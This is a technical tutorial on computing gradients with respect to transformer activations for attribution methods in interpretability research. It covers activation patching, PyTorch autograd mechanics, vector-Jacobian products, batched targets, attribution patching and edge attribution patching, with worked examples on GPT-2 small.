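# Computing Gradients Through Model Internals for Attribution Methods

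## Why differentiate with respect to a model's activations?

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. A network computes thousands to billions of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The methods score each activation by how much the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Researchers use these scores mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained model's behaviour through its internal computations, and usually to narrow down the candidates before running slower, more reliable experiments.

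A gradient is the rate at which an output changes with some quantity, and every library for training neural networks computes gradients. Training differentiates with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learns and then keeps, while attribution differentiates with respect to activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. Attribution does this because activation patching, an experiment that gives trustworthy answers, is very slow.

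### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. All these quantities are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. The computation from tokens to logits is called the forward pass.

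The model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents the token) plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A survey, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, writes one layer as two additions, leaving out the normalization step that rescales the stream before a block reads it:

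```
x_mid  = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + mlp(x_mid)
```

The attention block moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the tokens it can read, collects information from them in those proportions, and writes the result into the stream at that position. Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher can separate one head's contribution from the rest. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It computes a set of neurons, each a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the stream's values, and writes a combination of them back to the stream. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

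Much of this research began on GPT-2 small, an old and relatively small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and a 768-dimensional residual stream. It has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in total, each with its own activation at every token of the prompt.

### A pair of prompts and a metric

To score these parts, a researcher first has to choose a metric, the single number that the scores should explain. GPT-2 small produces roughly 50,000 logits at each position, which is too many to use, and most are unrelated to the behaviour in question.

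The standard example is indirect object identification, a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced through GPT-2 small. Two names occur in a sentence, one of them occurs again, and the model should finish with the name that has occurred only once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that proposed the method of that name, uses this pair:

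- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right next word is "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The right next word is "John".

The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and GPT-2 small gave that name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other (e^3.56).

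The two prompts differ in only one word. Both are in English, have the same grammar and call for a name at the end, so the model does the same processing to recognize these properties in both runs. The runs differ only in the identity of the repeated name and what the model computes from it. Subtracting one logit from the other similarly removes the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally.

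Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because it is nearly a linear function of the residual stream. Probability is not linear, so a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what it was before. But on a symmetric pair like this one, the logit difference ranges from a negative value to the matching positive value, so a change that damages the model and leaves both names equally likely moves the metric to zero, which looks like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. Nanda also averages over prompt pairs with the roles swapped, because GPT-2 small gives "John" a logit about 1 higher than "Mary" whatever the sentence.

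### Activation patching and its cost

Activation patching replaces one activation in a run with its value from another run and measures the change in the metric. The researcher saves the model's activations on the clean prompt, then runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of head 9 in layer 9 at the last token, with its saved value. The later layers then run with this replacement in place. If the logit difference shifts towards "Mary", this head's output carried information about which name to give.

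Researchers write most of this code in the PyTorch library, where the usual tool for such an interruption is a hook. A hook is a user-written function that PyTorch calls when a module (a building block of the network, such as an attention layer) runs or when a gradient reaches it. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a hook can inspect or change what passes through the module.

Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small in this way, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second occurrence of the subject restores the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, and patches at the positions in between have little effect. Patches at positions before the changed word have no effect because the two runs are identical up to that point.

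Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component that needs two inputs, A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Patching clean values into a corrupted run therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

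Both directions require one forward pass for every item the researcher wants to test. The running prompt has 14 tokens, so testing every head at every position of GPT-2 small takes 2,016 forward passes, which is easy. Testing every neuron takes 516,096. The number of passes grows with the length of the prompt and the size of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Even at an optimistic thousand forward passes a second, testing them all would take a month for a single pair of prompts, and a careful study averages over many pairs.

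### Parameters fixed, activations free

The faster route uses the backward pass, which starts from one output number, goes through the forward pass's operations in reverse, and applies the chain rule to compute how that number depends on each earlier quantity.

PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) describes how, in training, the forward pass makes a prediction, the backward pass computes the gradient of the prediction's error with respect to each parameter, and an optimizer then uses these gradients to adjust the parameters. Attribution instead computes the gradient of the metric with respect to the activations and leaves the parameters unchanged.

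Suppose a network has one parameter w = 2, an input x = 5, an activation a = w·x = 10 and a metric M = 3a = 30. The gradient of M with respect to w is 3x = 15, which a training step would use to change w. The gradient of M with respect to a is 3, which describes the effect of changing a while keeping w fixed. If another input gives a = 12, replacing 10 with 12 raises M by 3 × 2 = 6. This is exactly the increase that activation patching would measure, but the gradient gives it without running the patched network.

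Activation gradients also separate effects by token position, which parameter gradients do not. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a parameter's gradient sums its effects across all 14 positions of the Mary and John prompt. Each activation belongs to one position in one run, so activation gradients can show that a head matters only at the last token.

Differentiating with respect to activations is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradients for many activations. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each gradient by the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head separately.

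### When the slope misleads

The miniature network was linear, so its gradient gave the effect of a change of any size. Real networks are nonlinear. The gradient is the slope of the metric at the activation's current value, so it accurately describes the effect of a tiny change but contains no information about the effect of larger ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) as an example. It climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens out just below 1. At x = 1 its slope is about 0.034, so a method that relies on that slope predicts that taking x from 1 back to 0 would change f by 0.034. The true change is 0.993, nearly thirty times as much. The slope at x = 0 is 5, which gives a prediction about five times too large. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats an example from earlier work in which the function is flat at the point where the method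 measures it. The slope there is exactly zero, so the input receives no credit for a change it caused.

Transformers contain many such flat stretches. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to decide how much weight each token gets. Once a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to a query or key hardly moves the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. But swapping in the query from the other prompt may still send the weight to a different name. Kramár and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real patches in the open model Pythia-12B and found many important queries and keys that the gradient had ranked far too low.

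The size of the replacement also matters. In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to real patching for single heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Normalization helps explain this because it makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces everything at that position.

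The size of the errors in gradient estimates depends on the model and the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested fourteen model-task combinations and measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects in each. The average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small on the two-names task, head 11 of layer 4 ranked seventh by real patching but twenty-seventh by gradient, so a researcher who followed up only the top twenty would have missed it. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that the curvature of the component's own activation function predicts the error poorly.

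*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a worse case from robotics. In π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, the correlation between gradient estimates and real patching effects was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is only one model, and its architecture differs from a plain language model's, but the result is a good reason to check the agreement on each new model before relying on gradient estimates. Checking doesn't require patching every component. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in one test, and their method uses a small number of real patches to correct the remaining estimates.

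### From the formula to a working program

All these errors occur even when the gradient is correct. Computing a correct gradient is a separate difficulty, although the remaining arithmetic is only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. For x², for example, PyTorch saves x, because the derivative is 2x. A large model performs many operations at every token of the prompt, and the tensors PyTorch saves for them may not fit in GPU memory. If they don't fit, the program stops with an error.

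A wrong gradient can go unnoticed. Suppose a line of code accidentally detaches an attention layer's output from PyTorch's computation graph just before the model adds that output to the residual stream. PyTorch still tracks the sum, because the other term is tracked and one tracked term is enough. The backward pass finishes and returns tensors of the right shape with plausible values, but they omit every effect that passes through that attention layer.

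## How does one backward pass reach every activation?

When the backward pass reaches an operation, it already has the gradient of the metric with respect to the operation's output, and it uses this to compute the gradient with respect to the operation's inputs. By the time it reaches the start of the network, it has computed a gradient for every activation that the metric depends on.

### The Jacobian of a real layer

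The derivative of an operation with several inputs and several outputs is a matrix called the Jacobian. It has one row for each output number and one column for each input number, and each entry is the rate at which its row's output changes with its column's input. By the chain rule, the derivative of a sequence of operations is the product of their Jacobians.

For a real layer this matrix is enormous. An MLP block in GPT-2 small starts by multiplying the 768 numbers at each position by a weight matrix to get 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. For the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, the input is a tensor of shape [1, 14, 768] (one prompt, 14 positions, 768 numbers each) and the output has shape [1, 14, 3072]. That makes 10,752 numbers in and 43,008 out, so the Jacobian has about 462 million entries and takes 1.8 GB at four bytes per entry. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the Jacobian of this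 one multiplication would have 2.5 trillion entries and take about 10 TB.

Almost all of these entries are redundant. The step treats each position separately, so the entries linking different positions, such as an output at position 5 and an input at position 6, are zero. The rest are 14 identical copies of the weight matrix, which has only 2.4 million entries.

For each operation, the backward pass needs only the product of a vector v and the Jacobian matrix J, not J itself. This product, vᵀJ, is called the vector-Jacobian product (VJP). The vector v has one number for each output of the operation, and vᵀJ has one number for each input. If v is the gradient of the metric with respect to the outputs, vᵀJ is the gradient with respect to the inputs.

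Each type of operation has a short formula for this product. For the weight matrix, the VJP multiplies the 3,072 gradient values at each position by the transposed matrix, which takes as many multiplications as the forward step. The neurons' activation function acts on each number separately, so its VJP multiplies each gradient value by the function's slope at that neuron. For an addition, the VJP passes the same gradient to both terms. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) uses the same approach for the Jacobian of a network's output with respect to its parameters, which is also too large to build but has a structure that lets it be multiplied by vectors with little computation.

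Working backward from the metric reduces computation. The metric is a single number, so the pass starts with the metric's gradient with respect to itself, a vector of length one containing the number 1. Each VJP then turns one vector into another. Multiplying the Jacobians together from the input end would require full matrices at every step.

### Four numbers by hand

Take a = 2 and compute b = a², c = 3a and m = b·c, with m as the metric.

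```
forward              backward
a = 2                dm/dm = 1
b = a²  = 4          dm/db = c = 6
c = 3a  = 6          dm/dc = b = 4
m = b·c = 24         dm/da = 6·2a + 4·3 = 24 + 12 = 36
```

The backward pass starts at m = b·c. The derivative of m with respect to b is c, so b gets the gradient 6. The derivative with respect to c is b, so c gets 4. The square then turns b's gradient into 6 × 2a = 24, and the multiplication by 3 turns c's gradient into 4 × 3 = 12. Because a feeds both b and c, the backward pass adds these two gradients to get 24 + 12 = 36. Substituting for b and c gives m = 3a³, whose derivative 9a² is also 36 at a = 2. Raising a to 2.01 increases m by 0.362, close to the predicted 0.36.

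Summing gradients over branches is the general rule. *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation* (2026) describes backpropagation through any network as passing messages backwards along a graph of operations. A variable's gradient is the sum of the messages from all the operations that use it.

An activation's gradient therefore includes the effects along every path from that activation to the metric, but not along paths that bypass it. The gradient of 6 for b is the effect of changing b while holding c fixed, as an activation patch on b would. Replacing b = 4 with 5 raises m from 24 to 30. The gradient of 36 for a includes the effects through both b and c.

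In a transformer, every layer is a branch of this kind. The attention block computes x_mid = x + attention(x), so x affects the metric both directly through the addition and through the attention block. The gradient at x is the gradient at x_mid plus the VJP through the block. The backward pass carries one gradient down the residual stream, adding each block's contribution. All 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point, so at any one position their outputs have the same gradient, and their scores differ only because their activations differ.

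Attention also spreads the gradient across positions. The metric depends only on the logits at the last token, so after the final layer the gradient is zero at every other position. Going backward through the layers, an earlier position gets a nonzero gradient at the layer where some head at a later position read from it.

The worked example also shows which values the backward pass needs from the forward pass. The square needs a = 2, the product needs b = 4 and c = 6, and the multiplication by 3 needs only the constant. PyTorch calls the values it keeps for the backward pass saved tensors. In a large model, they take up most of the extra memory the backward pass requires.

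### What PyTorch records, and when

PyTorch records operations as they run, as its *Autograd mechanics* explains. Each result of a recorded operation has a `grad_fn` attribute that points to the object that will compute the VJP, and these linked objects form the autograd graph. PyTorch builds a new graph in every forward pass, so the model's code can contain ordinary loops and conditions, and the gradient describes the operations that ran. If a hook replaced an activation during the run, the gradient describes the model with that replacement in place.

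PyTorch records an operation only if at least one of its input tensors has the flag `requires_grad` set to true. Among new tensors, only parameters have it set to true by default. The result of a recorded operation also gets the flag, so one flagged tensor near the start is enough for PyTorch to record everything that depends on it. Inside a no-grad or inference-mode block, PyTorch records nothing, regardless of the flags.

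A leaf tensor is one that no recorded operation produced. In the example, a is a leaf, whereas b, c and m are non-leaf tensors, each with its own `grad_fn`. In a language model, the parameters are leaves and the activations are normally non-leaf tensors. Calling `.backward()` on the metric stores gradients only in leaf tensors that require them, in an attribute named `.grad`. After `m.backward()`, `a.grad` contains 36, but `b.grad` is empty. The pass computed 6 for b, used it to get the gradient for a, and then discarded it.

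These defaults suit training but not attribution, because they keep the parameter gradients and discard the activation gradients. Calling `requires_grad_(False)` on the model avoids the parameter gradients, but then no tensor has the flag, PyTorch records nothing, and `.backward()` fails with an error. The input token IDs can't carry the flag because they are integers, and PyTorch supports gradients only for floating-point and complex tensors (*Automatic differentiation package*, 2016). Researchers therefore usually set the flag on the output of the embedding layer, which is then a leaf from which the recording starts.

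PyTorch exposes saved tensors through attributes of `grad_fn` whose names begin with `_saved`. For b = a² with a = 2, `b.grad_fn._saved_self` returns 2. PyTorch saves whichever value the derivative formula uses, so it saves the input of a square but the output of an exponential, because eˣ is its own derivative.

Some functions have points with no derivative, but PyTorch must still return a gradient there. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has slope 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. For convex functions like ReLU, PyTorch uses the valid slope closest to zero, so ReLU's gradient at exactly zero is 0. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so PyTorch returns infinity, which can spread to every activation further back.

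PyTorch frees the graph and its saved tensors after the backward pass. A second backward pass over the same graph then raises an error unless the first call included `retain_graph=True`.

### Four ways to read an activation's gradient

The code below reads the gradient of b from the example in four ways. Each part needs a fresh forward pass because the backward pass in the previous part frees the graph.

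```
b.retain_grad()                              # 1. retain_grad
m.backward()
b.grad                                       # 6

grads = []                                   # 2. tensor hook
b.register_hook(lambda g: grads.append(g))
m.backward()
grads[0]                                     # 6

torch.autograd.grad(m, [a, b, c])            # 3. autograd.grad

# 36, 6, 4

z = torch.zeros_like(b, requires_grad=True)  # 4. zero tensor
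m = (b + z) * c
m.backward()
z.grad                                       # 6
```

Calling `retain_grad()` on a non-leaf tensor makes PyTorch keep its gradient in `.grad`, as it does for a leaf. This is the simplest change to existing code, but the call has to come before the backward pass. Gradients accumulate in `.grad`, so a second backward pass through the same graph, for example from another metric, adds to the first result unless the program clears `.grad` in between. Another prompt needs a new forward pass, which creates a new tensor with an empty `.grad`, so the program has to call `retain_grad()` on that tensor too.

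A tensor hook receives the gradient when the backward pass reaches its tensor. It can store the gradient, or compute a score from it and keep only the score. Keeping only the score saves a lot of memory on long prompts, because it replaces 768 gradient values per position with one number. The hook must return nothing, because PyTorch would use any returned tensor in place of the gradient.

`torch.autograd.grad` takes the metric and a list of tensors and returns a gradient for each tensor. It doesn't change any `.grad` attribute, so gradients don't accumulate there. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* documents that the tensors can also be passed in a dictionary, and the gradients then come back under the same keys. This is convenient when the activations are keyed by layer name.

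Using `autograd.grad` also catches a common mistake. If a hook saves a copy of an activation while the model continues with the original, the metric doesn't depend on the copy, so `autograd.grad` raises an error when the copy's gradient is requested. With `retain_grad()`, the copy's `.grad` would stay empty. Setting `materialize_grads=True` removes this protection because it returns zeros for unused tensors, and a zero looks like the score of an unimportant activation.

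JAX, a Python library from Google, differentiates functions with respect to their arguments, and an activation in the middle of a model isn't an argument. Programmers therefore usually pass the model a zero tensor as an extra argument and add it to the activation. Adding zeros doesn't change the activation, and a small change in the zero tensor would have the same effect as the same change in the activation, so the two gradients are equal. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John prompt, a zero tensor with shape [12, 14, 768] gives the gradients for all 12 layer outputs.

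The same method works in PyTorch, where the zero tensor is a leaf and needs no special call. The zero tensor must have the same shape as the activation, because PyTorch would add a tensor with only 768 entries at all 14 positions. Its gradient would then be the sum over the positions, for the same reason that a's gradient was the sum over b and c.

For most attribution code in PyTorch, `autograd.grad` is the best default because it raises an error for unused tensors. A hook is better when the gradients don't all fit in memory at once.

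### One metric or many targets

A backward pass can start from several numbers, but it computes only the gradient of their weighted sum. In PyTorch, the argument `grad_outputs` sets the weights, which form the vector in the vector-Jacobian product. With weight 1 for the logit of "Mary" and −1 for the logit of "John", the result is the gradient of the logit difference, which can't be separated back into the gradients of the two logits. A researcher who follows Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to check both logits therefore needs two backward passes. Nanda's attribution patching needs only one because it explains a single metric, however many activations it scores.

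*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper, introduced attribution graphs, which describe how a model's internal features influence one another on a given prompt. The method replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the blocks' output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each active feature is a node in the graph, and the weight of an edge is the direct effect of one feature on a later one. Every feature is therefore a target as well as a source, so a graph can have thousands of targets.

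*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) expresses the weight of an edge as a product of three things: the vector that the source feature writes into the model, the Jacobian of the computation between the two features, and the vector that the target feature uses to read its input. Multiplying the Jacobian by the target's vector first is a VJP, so it takes one backward pass from the target. This pass produces a vector at each earlier layer and position. Computing the weight for each source feature then takes only a dot product between that vector and what the source writes there.

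*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building these graphs, repeats this pass for each target. It holds the attention patterns and normalization factors constant and blocks the gradient at earlier MLP outputs, which makes the direct effects exact for the simplified model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which many image generators use, and also computes all edges into a target with a single VJP.

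The number of targets limits the size of the graph. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, which slows the computation and can make the table of edges too large to store. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, which still requires 7,500 backward passes per prompt, one for each feature.

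### Packing targets into the batch dimension

Language models can process a batch of prompts at once without the prompts affecting one another. So if a researcher adds up the metrics of 16 prompts and runs one backward pass from the sum, each prompt's activations get a gradient only from that prompt's own metric. The batching trick uses 16 copies of the same prompt and gives each copy its own target.

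Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, apply it to trace why models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. Their graph connects the hidden states (the residual stream vectors) at one layer with those at a later layer. For a prompt of n tokens, each of the n hidden states at the later layer is a target. The procedure for B targets at a time has five steps:

1. Run one ordinary forward and backward pass from the metric, and store the gradient at every hidden state.
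2. Copy the earlier layer's hidden states B times, which turns a tensor of shape [1, n, d] into one of shape [B, n, d], where d is the width of the residual stream.
3. Run the layers between the two on all copies.
4. Build a tensor of output gradients with the same shape, [B, n, d]. In each copy it is zero everywhere except at that copy's own target position, where it contains the stored gradient.
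5. Run one backward pass with this tensor as `grad_outputs`. Multiply the resulting gradients by the earlier hidden states and sum over the d dimensions, which gives the effect of all n earlier positions on each of the B targets.

The number of backward passes falls from n to n/B, rounded up. For the 14-token prompt, a batch of 8 reduces the count from 14 to 2. Prompts from GAIA2, one of the benchmarks that Tan and colleagues used, average 12,374 tokens, so the same batch size reduces the count for each pair of layers from 12,374 to 1,547. Tan and colleagues also skip targets whose scores are below a threshold.

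The total amount of arithmetic stays the same, and the speed-up comes from the GPU doing more of it in parallel. Tan and colleagues timed the method on the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family, using a single Nvidia A100. Each entry gives seconds and peak memory:

| Prompt length | 1 target at a time | 8 targets | 16 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 s, 3.5 MB | 0.05 s, 27.9 MB | 0.02 s, 55.8 MB |
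| 252 tokens | 1.26 s, 13.7 MB | 0.14 s, 107.1 MB | 0.09 s, 215.3 MB |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 s, 42.4 MB | 0.77 s, 327.0 MB | 0.63 s, 643.6 MB |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 s, 89.2 MB | 2.67 s, 648.9 MB | 3.45 s, 1,290.0 MB |

At 252 tokens, a batch of 16 is 14 times as fast as single targets and uses 16 times the memory. At 1,508 tokens, a batch of 8 is only 2.3 times as fast, and a batch of 16 is slower than a batch of 8. A long prompt probably keeps the GPU busy by itself, leaving little capacity for extra copies. Finding the best batch size therefore requires a short timing test on the actual prompts. The best size also depends on the model. With 8 targets at 1,508 tokens, the time rose from 2.41 seconds on the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 13.33 seconds on the 8-billion one.

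Tan and colleagues took the trick from Hanna and colleagues' work on transcoder features. According to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a version of the *circuit-tracer* library defaults to a batch size of 256 and a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. With these settings, 30 batched passes are enough to cover every node.

PyTorch also has a built-in alternative, which is to call `torch.autograd.grad` with `is_grads_batched=True`. This computes a VJP for each vector along the first dimension of `grad_outputs` in one call. The model runs forward only once, so there is only one copy of the saved tensors, but the gradients in the backward pass still take B times the space. PyTorch's developers label the feature experimental and warn that some operations may run slowly with it.

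### Forward mode

Forward-mode differentiation runs in the same direction as the model. It starts from a small change in one input and computes, alongside each value, how fast that value changes. In the example, if a changes at rate 1, then b changes at rate 2a = 4 and c at rate 3. The rate for m is 4 × c + 3 × b = 24 + 12 = 36, which matches the backward pass.

Both modes give 36, but their intermediate numbers differ. The backward pass gave the effect of a, b and c on m, whereas forward mode gives the effect of a on b, c and m. In matrix terms, forward mode computes the Jacobian-vector product (JVP), Jv, where v is a vector of input changes. The names are easy to confuse, and usage varies. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* calls the backward pass a Jacobian-vector product, the opposite of PyTorch's convention. The reliable way to tell the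 two modes apart is to check whether the vector belongs to the outputs or to the inputs.

Forward mode takes less computation than reverse mode when there are few sources and many targets. One forward-mode pass finds how a direction in the residual stream affects all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 logits, while reverse mode would need a VJP for every logit. Scoring the 516,096 neuron activations of the Mary and John prompt against one metric takes one backward pass in reverse mode but 516,096 passes in forward mode. Forward mode also needs no saved tensors, because each rate of change is computed alongside its value and the program can discard both once later steps have used them. A forward-mode pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes, since each weight matrix has to multiply both the values and their rates of change.

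Activation patching is a strong alternative to forward mode for attribution. With a single source, one ordinary forward pass with the patch in place gives the true effect on every output. It takes about half the compute and doesn't assume that the model is linear. Forward mode is worth the extra compute only when you need the derivative itself, for example to check a gradient from the backward pass.

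PyTorch supports forward mode in `torch.autograd.forward_ad`, which pairs each tensor with its rate of change in a "dual tensor". The module was still in beta as of June 2026. The developers plan to support more operations before calling it stable, but they don't expect the function signatures to change. An operation without a forward-mode formula raises an error, so a model may need small changes before a JVP will run. The headline changes in version 2.15, released in October, concern communication between GPUs, number formats and supported hardware (PyTorch, 2026).

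## How is attribution patching computed?

Attribution patching treats the metric as a linear function of each activation and uses the gradient as the slope.

### The formula

Let M(a) be the metric on the corrupted prompt when one activation is set to a and the later layers run as usual. The activation equals a_corr in the ordinary corrupted run, so patching in the clean value a_clean changes the metric by M(a_clean) − M(a_corr).

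A Taylor expansion describes a smooth function near a point. It starts from the function's value there, adds the slope times the distance moved, and then adds terms in the square, cube and higher powers of that distance. Attribution patching keeps the slope term and drops the higher ones:

```
M(a_clean) − M(a_corr)  ≈  (a_clean − a_corr) · ∇M(a_corr)
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (1, 4) in the corrupted run and (3, 3) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The difference is (2, −1), so the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. Attribution patching predicts that this patch would raise the logit difference by 1.2.

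### Two forward passes and one backward pass

In the code below, `run_and_save` stands for a function that runs the model with hooks and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations.

```
# 1. Clean run: save the activations; no graph needed
with torch.no_grad():
    _, clean = run_and_save(model, clean_tokens)

# 2. Corrupted run: save the activations and keep the graph
logits, corr = run_and_save(model, corrupted_tokens)
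metric = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]

# 3. One backward pass from the metric
grads = torch.autograd.grad(metric, list(corr.values()))

# 4. Scores for every saved activation
with torch.no_grad():
    scores = {name: ((clean[name] - corr[name]) * g).sum(-1)
              for name, g in zip(corr, grads)}
```

Step 4 runs without gradient tracking because the corrupted activations are still attached to the computation graph, so PyTorch would otherwise record this arithmetic too and keep the gradients in memory. For the heads of one GPT-2 small layer on the 14-token prompt, a saved tensor might have the shape [1, 14, 12, 64], with 64 numbers per head at each position. Summing over the last dimension leaves one score per head and position. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions, because the subtraction compares activations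 position by position.

Because the estimate is linear, scores add up within a layer. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda warns that this doesn't hold across layers. The gradient for a head in layer 7 includes that head's effects through layer 8, so adding a layer 8 head's score counts some effects twice.

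Nanda's figure of a 30,000-fold speed-up comes from counting passes in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The final arithmetic adds a negligible amount, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, and 120,000 / 4 = 30,000.

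Nanda acknowledges that this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of attribution patching. A sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patch positions separately only for the heads that matter. Attribution patching takes about 300 times less compute than that first sweep. Its advantage is larger for neurons because there are far more of them than heads.

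### Taking the gradient at the clean input

The same method can estimate the effect of patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. The backward pass then runs on the clean prompt, and the score is (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇M(a_clean). This score approximates the test of whether an activation is necessary. An activation that supports the right answer now gets a negative score, because corrupting it lowers the logit difference.

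The two versions use different slopes and can disagree. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applied both to attention heads in a model that processes images and text and found largely the same top heads. Kramár and colleagues saw a bigger difference on the two-names task in Pythia-12B. Their improved version of attribution patching ranked components notably worse when the real patches went from clean to corrupted, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

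Some metrics work only if the gradient is taken on a particular run. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is a common measure of how much a patch changes the model's output. If the reference is the model's clean output, the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so the gradient there is zero and every activation gets a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this by using task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

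Attribution does not require a second prompt. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient on the clean run and reversing the sign estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. Nanda finds this useful for seeing which connections between tokens matter on any text. But without a corrupted prompt as a control, the scores also reflect general processing, such as recognizing that the next word should be a name.

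### Scoring the connections between components

Scores for single components show which heads matter but not which heads read from which. To find these connections, researchers treat the model as a graph. Each head or MLP block is a node, and an edge runs from an earlier node's output to a later node's input. A head has three inputs, one each for its queries, keys and values (the vectors it copies from the tokens it attends to). Patching an edge changes the earlier node's output only for that one later input, while the rest of the model receives the original output.

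GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges if the embedding counts as one node. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that exhaustive patching needs a forward pass for each edge. Syed and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching, scores them all from the same three passes:

```
score(u → v) = (out_u_clean − out_u_corr) · ∂M/∂in_v
```

Here out_u is what node u writes to the residual stream and in_v is what node v reads. Syed and colleagues take the gradient on the clean run and ignore the sign, but the reasoning is the same for either run. Because in_v is the sum of all earlier outputs, a small change in any of them changes in_v by the same amount. All edges into v therefore share one gradient, and at each position a single matrix multiplication gives the scores for every pair of nodes.

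The shared gradient must include only the effects that pass through v. The gradient of the residual stream combines the effects of every component that reads the stream, so it can't be used directly. One solution is to give each of these components its own copy of the stream with `clone()`, so that PyTorch computes a separate gradient for each copy. The other, which Nanda used, is to take the gradient at a head's query vector, multiply it by the transposed query weight matrix, and divide by the normalization factor, treating that factor as fixed.

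At larger scales the dot products become the bottleneck, since their number grows with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B, even with only one node per MLP layer, the dot products already take more compute than the quantities they combine.

Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out by hand the circuit, meaning the small set of edges that performs the task. They compared it with ACDC, an algorithm that uses real patches to remove unimportant edges. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on the third.

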